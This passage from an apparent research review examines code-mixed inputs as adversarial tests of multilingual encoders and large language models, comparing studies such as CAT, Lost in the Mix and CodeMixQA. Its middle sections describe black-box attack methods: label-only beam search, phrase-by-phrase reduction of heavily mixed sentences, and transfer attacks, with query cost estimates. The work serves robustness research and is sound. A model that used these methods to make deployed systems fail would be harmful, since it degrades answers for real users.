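*Improving Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2024) later reported that randomly replacing too many words harms transfer. Its method estimates how much each word matters to the sentence, starts with easy replacements and gradually moves to harder ones. The method set new records on three cross-lingual tasks in ten languages. CAT uses a replacement probability of 0.5 throughout, and a gradual increase might improve it.

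The quality of the replacements matters too. *Data Augmentation Techniques for Machine Translation of Code-Switched Texts* (2023) warns that dictionary words with the wrong sense can harm a translation model. Sentences that follow linguistic rules can still sound unnatural, and all the annotators gave a low rating to one that obeyed the equivalence constraint. In their survey, Mazumder and Anil list newer methods. Some use a model to choose words that suit the context, which avoids ungrammatical replacements, and others have a language model write the mixed sentences.

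### Do the plots show language-independent representations?

Tan and Joty believe that CAT works because it makes the model represent a sentence in much the same way whatever its language. Their direct evidence is a set of t-SNE plots, which show vectors with many dimensions as points in two dimensions, keeping nearby vectors close together. They ran each XNLI sentence separately through XLM-R base and plotted the vector that the model passes to its output layer, with a colour for each language.

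In t-SNE plots, Chinese, Hindi, Thai and Urdu sentences form separate clusters for the English-only model but are much less clearly separated for the CAT model. Tan and Joty conclude that XLM-R keeps languages in separate regions and that CAT brings them together. Qin and colleagues published a similar plot for CoSDA-ML, based on 100 sentences for each of three kinds of request.

Separate clusters are fairly good evidence that the vectors contain information about the language. A lack of clusters is weaker evidence that the vectors don't contain it, because a two-dimensional plot can't preserve everything in a vector with hundreds of numbers. A simple classifier trained on the vectors might still identify the language.

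Overlap between languages is not enough. A model that gave every sentence the same vector would be perfectly independent of language but useless. DANN, whose training specifically discourages language information, has by far the lowest clean accuracy. The important test is whether a sentence lies closer to its own translation than to other sentences, and coloured dots don't show which points are translations of each other.

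Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Here Nor There*, measured this directly. They collected 21,139 sentences in three versions: English, Hindi in Devanagari, and a Hindi–English mixture in Latin letters. For each sentence, the encoder had to pick the matching version from eleven candidates of similar length. Guessing would succeed 9 per cent of the time.

They tested mBERT and XLM-R base alongside versions that other researchers had pretrained further on real code-mixed text. The Hing models were trained on this text in Latin letters, and the "Mixed" versions were also trained on text in Devanagari. The table gives the percentage of correct matches from each model's last layer, averaged over both directions.

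| Model | English and mixed | English and Hindi | Hindi and mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 48.8 | 54.3 | 32.7 |
| Hing-mBERT | 62.3 | 32.9 | 26.8 |
| Hing-mBERT-Mixed | 64.4 | 51.3 | 49.2 |
| XLM-R | 50.6 | 56.6 | 39.4 |
| Hing-RoBERTa | 68.5 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed | 89.7 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

Further pretraining on mixed text in Latin letters brought English and the mixed text closer together but pushed English and Hindi apart. For XLM-R, correct matches between English and Hindi fell from 56.6 to 21.3 per cent. Adapting a model to mixed messages in this way could therefore make it worse at relating English text to Hindi text.

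Mazumder and colleagues' own results include a clear exception to the trade-off they describe as general. In the last layer, Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed improves on XLM-R for all three pairs, including English and Hindi. Averaged over all layers, its English–Hindi score is slightly lower than XLM-R's (65.8 against 68.4 per cent), so a small trade-off remains. Keeping Hindi in its own script seems to prevent most of the damage.

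The results also show that the t-SNE plots reveal little about the quality of a model's representations. In the plots of models adapted to mixed text, English and mixed sentences merge into one region while Hindi stays apart. Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed is the best at matching translations, but the languages merge less completely in its plot, where the mixed sentences lie between English and Hindi and overlap only partly with each.

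As a remedy, Mazumder and colleagues trained the encoders further on the three versions of each sentence, with an added loss that falls as the versions' vectors become more similar. For mBERT, matching improved for all three pairs, and English–Hindi rose from 54.3 to 72.4 per cent. XLM-R improved on both pairs that involve mixed text but lost about 2.6 points on English–Hindi. A variant without the added loss also did well, so training on parallel sentences may account for much of the benefit.

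Unlike this kind of pretraining, CAT uses labelled English examples, mixes in fourteen languages and keeps most of them in their own scripts. Its high score on pairs in different languages suggests that it did not push the languages apart. Still, the test Mazumder and colleagues used would be easy to run on a CAT model and would provide much better evidence than the plots.

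## Testing large language models with code-mixed questions

Tan and Joty attacked encoders that were fine-tuned for one task and gave a probability for every possible answer. A large language model writes its answer as text, and many people can use one only through a company's paid service. A search like Bumblebee's is still possible, but it has less information to guide it and each query may cost money.

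In the tests of large language models described below, the experimenters mix each question by a fixed procedure and measure how much accuracy falls. They don't search for the most damaging mixture, so their results are comparable with random mixing, which lowered XLM-R large's accuracy on XNLI by about 14 points, and not with Bumblebee's worst case.

### What changes when the model writes its answer

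To test a generative model on an inference pair, the experimenter puts both sentences into a prompt, asks for a label and reads it from the reply. Only some services return probabilities along with the text. Even with probabilities, the loss is harder to define than for an encoder, because there are many ways to word "contradiction" and the probability is spread over all of them. Asking for a single letter or digit largely avoids this problem.

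The wording of the prompt can affect a model's score more than code-mixing does. In one experiment described below, an added instruction lowered a 70-billion-parameter model's score by up to 17 points, while code-mixing alone had lowered it by 3 or 4. An attacker who wants to test whether a model understands the question should keep the instructions fixed and in plain English, since the model may also answer wrongly because it misread the instructions.

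Generative models often choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. This is a problem for a search that counts a single wrong answer as a success. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 98 per cent of the time and mixing makes no difference. The model would still have a 99.7 per cent chance (1 − 0.98²⁸⁰) of giving at least one wrong answer over the 280 queries that Bumblebee may need for a 20-position sentence. Experimenters should switch off the random choice if the service allows it. Otherwise, they should repeat both the successful mixture and the English original several times before claiming a success.

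The cost of an attack depends mainly on how much text the model generates. Attacking the whole XNLI test set would take about 1.4 million queries. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per million tokens, this would cost 140 dollars with 100 tokens per query, but about 1,500 dollars if the model also generated 1,000 tokens of reasoning each time. Attacking a few hundred pairs would be cheap either way, so a service's query limit could be a bigger obstacle than the price.

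### Searching with answers only

If the attacker sees only the predicted label, beam search can't rank the mixtures that leave the answer unchanged. If the service can give different answers to the same input, the attacker can estimate the probability of the correct label by sending each mixture ten times and counting the correct replies. A mixture that leaves this probability at 0.95 will usually get nine or ten correct replies, and one that lowers it to 0.51 will get about five. The search can then continue as before, with ten times as many queries.

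Another method needs fewer queries. The attacker sends random, heavily mixed versions of the sentence until the model gets one wrong, then goes through that version phrase by phrase, restoring the English wherever doing so leaves the answer wrong. For a sentence with 20 replaced phrases, the restoring takes only 20 queries. The final sentence is close to the original, which makes it easier for a person to check.

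An attacker can use another model to find an adversarial sentence and then send it to the target in a single query, but this works only if both models fail on the same sentences.

In question answering, a falling F1 score can guide the search even without the model's probabilities. This helps much more with long answers than with a year or a surname, which is usually either right or wrong.

### Replacing nouns in existing tests

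Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Mix*, tested eight models on mixed versions of XNLI, Belebele and MMLU. Belebele has multiple-choice questions about short passages, and MMLU has them on many academic and professional subjects. English was the matrix language, and Arabic, French, German or Chinese was the embedded language. In one version they replaced nouns where the grammar of both languages allowed it. In another they replaced about 20 per cent of the words at random.

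They compared two ways of making the noun version. In the first, which resembled Bumblebee, an aligner matched the English words to an existing translation, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made the replacements. In the second, Claude replaced the nouns with placeholders and then filled them from the translation, without an aligner. They asked GPT-4o, another language model, to choose the better sentence. It chose the second method's sentences more often for all four languages, from 53–47 for German to 66–34 for Chinese.

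GPT-4o's instructions covered fluency, grammar, the depth of mixing and coherence, but not whether the sentence had kept its meaning. Bilingual annotators judged only whether Claude or GPT-4o wrote more natural sentences. These comparisons therefore don't show that the correct answers stayed correct after the mixing.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over all the questions in the three tests. The ranges cover the four embedded languages.

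| Model | English | Nouns replaced | 20% of words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54 | 47–50 | 43–51 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 56 | 49–52 | 50–52 |
| ALLaM 7B | 58 | 52–55 | 51–56 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 47–52 | 49–53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61 | 52–57 | 53–57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 48–52 | 50–54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 66–67 | 67–68 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69 | 65–66 | 66 |

Every model did worse with every language. When nouns were replaced, the two largest models lost 3 or 4 points and the others lost between 3 and 11.

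Mohamed and colleagues found the same trend in all three tests, but they plotted the XNLI results in a chart and printed exact figures only for the average, which can hide differences between the tests. Llama 3.1 70B scored 77 per cent on MMLU in English and 70 per cent overall, so its combined score on Belebele and XNLI must have been below 70. The small overall loss is therefore a poor guide to how much mixing harms inference.

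The researchers had expected random replacement to lower scores more than noun replacement because it ignores grammar. But of the 32 combinations of model and language, scores were higher with random replacement in 20 and lower in 3. Grammar may still matter, since the two versions also replace different words. Nouns carry much of a question's meaning, while a random fifth of the words includes many articles and prepositions.

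### English words in other languages

Mohamed and colleagues also put English nouns into questions in the other four languages, which usually raised accuracy. The next table compares their results for Arabic, in per cent.

| Model | Arabic | Arabic with English nouns | English with Arabic nouns | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 48 | 47 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 44 | 48 | 59 |
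| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47 | 52 | 52 | 61 |
| ALLaM 7B | 51 | 52 | 55 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 66 | 66 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63 | 66 | 65 | 69 |

Every model's score on the mixed questions falls between its scores on plain Arabic and plain English, and it makes little difference which language supplies the grammar. ALLaM, which was built for Arabic, gains only one point when English nouns replace the Arabic ones in Arabic questions, while Mistral gains 13. The simplest explanation is that these models handle English better than Arabic, so English nouns make an Arabic question easier and Arabic nouns make an English one harder.

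French is a better test of whether mixing itself lowers accuracy, because the large models are nearly as good in French as in English. Qwen 2.5 72B scores 68 per cent in French and 69 in English, but 65 on English questions with French nouns. Poor French can't explain that drop, since the model does better on questions entirely in French. But it also scores 68 on French questions with English nouns, so mixing doesn't always lower its accuracy. Some of the French nouns may simply have been poor replacements.

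Adding more languages did not reliably lower accuracy. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 77 per cent in English to 72 with Arabic and Chinese nouns, 70 with French and German nouns, and 70 with all four languages. Mistral 7B scored 53, 56 and 55 on the same three mixtures.

Extra languages helped Bumblebee far more, because it can use whichever one does the most damage in a given sentence. Mohamed and colleagues told Claude to borrow evenly from all the languages, including those the model handles well. Their result is therefore not evidence that large language models would resist an attacker who can choose among many languages.

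### Factual questions in sixteen mixtures

CodeMixQA, which Winata and colleagues published in 2026, covers more languages and newer models. They started with 1,000 short questions from SimpleQA Verified, a test of factual knowledge that is hard even in English. The questions come without a passage, so the model has to both interpret the question and recall the answer.

The researchers mixed English with twelve languages, including Spanish and Toba Batak, a language of Sumatra. Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Urdu each appear in both their own script and Latin letters, making 16 variants. For each variant, GPT-5.2 wrote four versions of every question. One switches languages at random, one is meant to sound natural, one puts words from the other language into English grammar, and one puts English words into the other language's grammar.

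The table shows the scores of the eleven models, with the average over the four kinds of mixture.

| Model | English | Mixed | Relative fall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.90 | 8.10 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.00 | 11.38 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.50 | 17.21 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8.40 | 8.38 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 23.70 | 20.84 | 12.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.40 | 5.16 | 4.4 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 7.60 | 7.57 | 0.4 |
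| OLMo 3.1 32B | 8.60 | 6.59 | 23.4 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.30 | 16.48 | 26.1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28.30 | 22.23 | 21.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.10 | 36.83 | 8.2 |

Winata and colleagues call these scores F1 in their main table and accuracy in their detailed tables. They used Qwen3 30B to judge the answers, so the scores may not be the word-overlap F1 used in the XQuAD experiments.

They report an average fall of about 11 per cent. This is a relative fall, since the average loss is 2.3 points. They probably got the figure by averaging the last column, which gives 11.8 per cent. Averaging the models' scores before calculating the fall gives 13.5 per cent, because models with high scores then count for more.

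Losses also varied widely around the average. Qwen3 4B and OLMo 3 32B lost almost nothing, but they answered so few questions correctly in English that their scores could not have fallen much. GPT-OSS 20B lost a quarter of its score. GPT-4.1, the best model, lost 3.3 percentage points.

Latin letters affected the models differently. GPT-OSS 20B scored 19.15 on Marathi mixtures in Devanagari and 11.70 in Latin letters. GPT-4.1's score hardly changed (35.68 and 35.05), and Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better in Latin letters for all four languages. In Tan and Joty's Hindi experiment, Latin letters lowered scores for all four encoders, but those scores came from a worst-case search.

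### Natural questions and easy questions

Native speakers rated 100 questions from each variant on a scale of 1 to 5 for naturalness and for how well the question kept its original meaning. The table compares the average ratings with the average score of the eleven models.

| Kind of mixture | Naturalness | Meaning | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random switches | 3.53 | 4.27 | 14.51 |
| Written to sound natural | 3.68 | 4.22 | 14.58 |
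| English grammar | 2.99 | 3.98 | 14.94 |
| Other language's grammar | 3.88 | 4.45 | 14.42 |

People liked the mixtures with the other language's grammar best, and the models did worst on them. Winata and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off between natural text and model performance. The evidence for a general trade-off is weak, because nearly all of the half-point difference in model scores between the two kinds of grammar comes from the two GPT-OSS models. Without them, the difference is 0.08 points.

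The ratings are also rough. Most languages had only one rater. For Toba Batak, the average ratings for naturalness and meaning are identical or almost identical for every kind of mixture, which suggests that the rater didn't judge the two separately.

Some of the fall in the models' scores may come from questions whose meaning has changed. Toba Batak has the lowest ratings for meaning, around 2.6 out of 5, and GPT-4.1 also scores lowest in that language (33.58). GPT-4.1 may be weak in Toba Batak, but GPT-5.2 may also have written the Toba Batak badly.

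### Where a mixed question lies between two languages

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, looked for the cause inside the models. They took the CodeMixQA questions in nine languages and added a version entirely in the non-English language. The average F1 of ten models was 14.8 in English, 11.3 with English grammar and words from the other language, 8.7 with the other language's grammar, and 6.7 entirely in the other language.

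As with Arabic in the earlier experiment, scores on mixed questions fall, on average, between the scores for each language alone. Three of the Qwen models are exceptions. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, scores 11.8 in the other language alone but 10.4 when English words replace some of the text. Mixing itself seems to lower these models' scores.

These drops of 24 and 41 per cent are much larger than the 11 per cent that Winata and colleagues report, although the questions come from the same collection. Park and colleagues required a short answer in English, switched off the Qwen models' reasoning where they could, and scored answers by word overlap. A correct answer in Korean would get no credit, which could explain part of the difference.

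To see how a model represents a mixed question, they averaged the vectors of its tokens at each layer and did the same for the two plain versions. Their measure, anchor bias, compares the cosine similarities:

anchor bias = cos(mixed, English) − cos(mixed, other language)

A positive anchor bias means that the mixed question is closer to its English version. Even unrelated questions have very similar vectors in these models, with average similarities from 0.79 to 0.98. Each similarity is therefore corrected by subtracting μ, the average similarity of unrelated questions, and dividing the result by 1 − μ. In an invented example, μ is 0.90, and a mixed question has a similarity of 0.95 to its English version and 0.93 to its Korean one. The corrected similarities are 0.5 and 0.3, so the anchor bias is their difference, 0.2.

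In the upper half of the layers, the average bias was +0.25 for questions with English grammar and −0.32 for those with the other language's grammar. Park and colleagues conclude that a model follows the language that supplies the grammar, and that it does worse as the question moves away from English.

But the questions with English grammar also contain more English: 59 per cent of their tokens, compared with 40 per cent in the others. Park and colleagues repeated the comparison using only questions with 45 to 55 per cent English tokens. Measured question by question, the gap between the two kinds of grammar shrank from 1.30 to 0.38 for Aya-Expanse-8B and from 1.74 to 0.55 for Qwen3.5-9B. Grammar still has an effect, but the share of English words appears to account for most of the original gap.

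A test with Korean supports the same conclusion. On a scale where plain English is +1 and plain Korean is −1, English words in Korean order scored +0.65 and Korean words in English order scored −0.88. The language of the words determined the sign of the score, and word order shifted it only part of the way toward the other language.

### Prompts, training and changes inside the model

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that the text mixes languages. Mohamed and colleagues began each prompt with "You are an expert in understanding code-switched text", named the two languages and asked for the best answer. On the questions with replaced nouns, Qwen 2.5 72B's score rose from 65–66 per cent to 70–72 per cent, but Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 66–67 to 50–64 per cent and Llama 3.2 3B's from 47–50 to 31–34 per cent.

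Qwen's new scores are higher than its 69 per cent in plain English, but the English questions had no such instruction. The instruction also told the model to answer with a letter or a digit, which could raise or lower scores in any language. Llama 3.2 3B scored not far above chance, which looks more like trouble with the answer format than a sudden inability to understand French or Arabic. Adding the same instruction to the plain English questions would show how much of each change is due to code-mixing.

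Fine-tuning gave a small gain. Mohamed and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 14,600 examples made from translated TED talks. The training task was to write a mixed sentence from an English sentence and its translation, so the model did not practise answering mixed questions. Accuracy rose by 3 points with French nouns and 4 with Arabic ones. The Arabic gain recovered about a third of the 11 points the model had lost.

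A survey by Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, recommends prompting for prototypes and further training for systems in regular use. For training, it advises keeping the instructions in a language the model knows well, such as English, and mixing only the content. It also recommends filtering out unnatural sentences first, citing a study in which a small filtered set worked better than the full synthetic collection. Tan and Joty trained on all their random mixtures, so filtering might improve their method too. The survey's advice to convert other scripts into Latin letters looks less safe, given how much GPT-OSS 20B's performance dropped on Marathi.

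Park and colleagues tried to correct the model while it reads the question. Their method, CANVAS, calculates the average vector of the question's English tokens and moves the vectors of the other tokens towards it in the last 30 per cent of the layers:

new vector = (1 − α) × old vector + α × English average

The strength α lies between 0.05 and 0.75 and is larger for questions further from English. CANVAS raised the average F1 of each of the 13 models tested by 0.1 to 1.7 points.

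One of their controls casts doubt on the explanation. CANVAS raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score from 6.81 to 8.75, but using the English average from an unrelated question still raised it to 8.65. Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from something other than the content of the question's own English words, perhaps a general push towards English. CANVAS also requires access to the model's internal vectors, so customers of a commercial service can't apply it themselves.

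### The newest results and the missing worst case

Park and colleagues also tested three newer models through an online service, without CANVAS. These are their F1 scores on the same questions, averaged over all four kinds of mixture.

| Model | English | Mixed | Other language | Relative fall when mixed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.97 | 16.86 | 11.28 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.42 | 20.78 | 9.34 | 26.9 |
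| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.59 | 17.71 | 16.05 | 9.6 |

Park and colleagues call these frontier models and conclude that greater scale doesn't remove the problem. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini are the smaller, cheaper models of their families, so the table can't show how the strongest models of late 2026 handle mixed questions. In the satire test by Smădu and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna lost only about one point on the full set of mixed Romanian sentences, but a model with partial understanding can do that task more easily than it can answer a precise factual question.

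These scores measure typical rather than worst-case performance. An attacker who could choose among many mixtures of each question would probably push GPT-4.1's CodeMixQA average below 36.83. As the results for XLM-R large showed, a small average loss does not rule out a much larger loss under an adversarial search.

CodeMixQA could give a first estimate of a model's accuracy under attack without any new mixtures. It contains 64 versions of each question, with four kinds of mixture in each of 16 variants. An experimenter could count a question as correct only if the model answers all 64 versions correctly. This is a small search that needs only the model's answers, and an attacker with more candidates could lower accuracy at least as much.

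The test would need a control for chance. A model that answers each version correctly 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get all 64 right only about 4 per cent of the time. The experimenter should therefore also ask the plain English question 64 times, and attribute only the additional failures to mixing. They would also have to check the translations in the versions that the model gets wrong most often, because the test would tend to select mistranslated questions.
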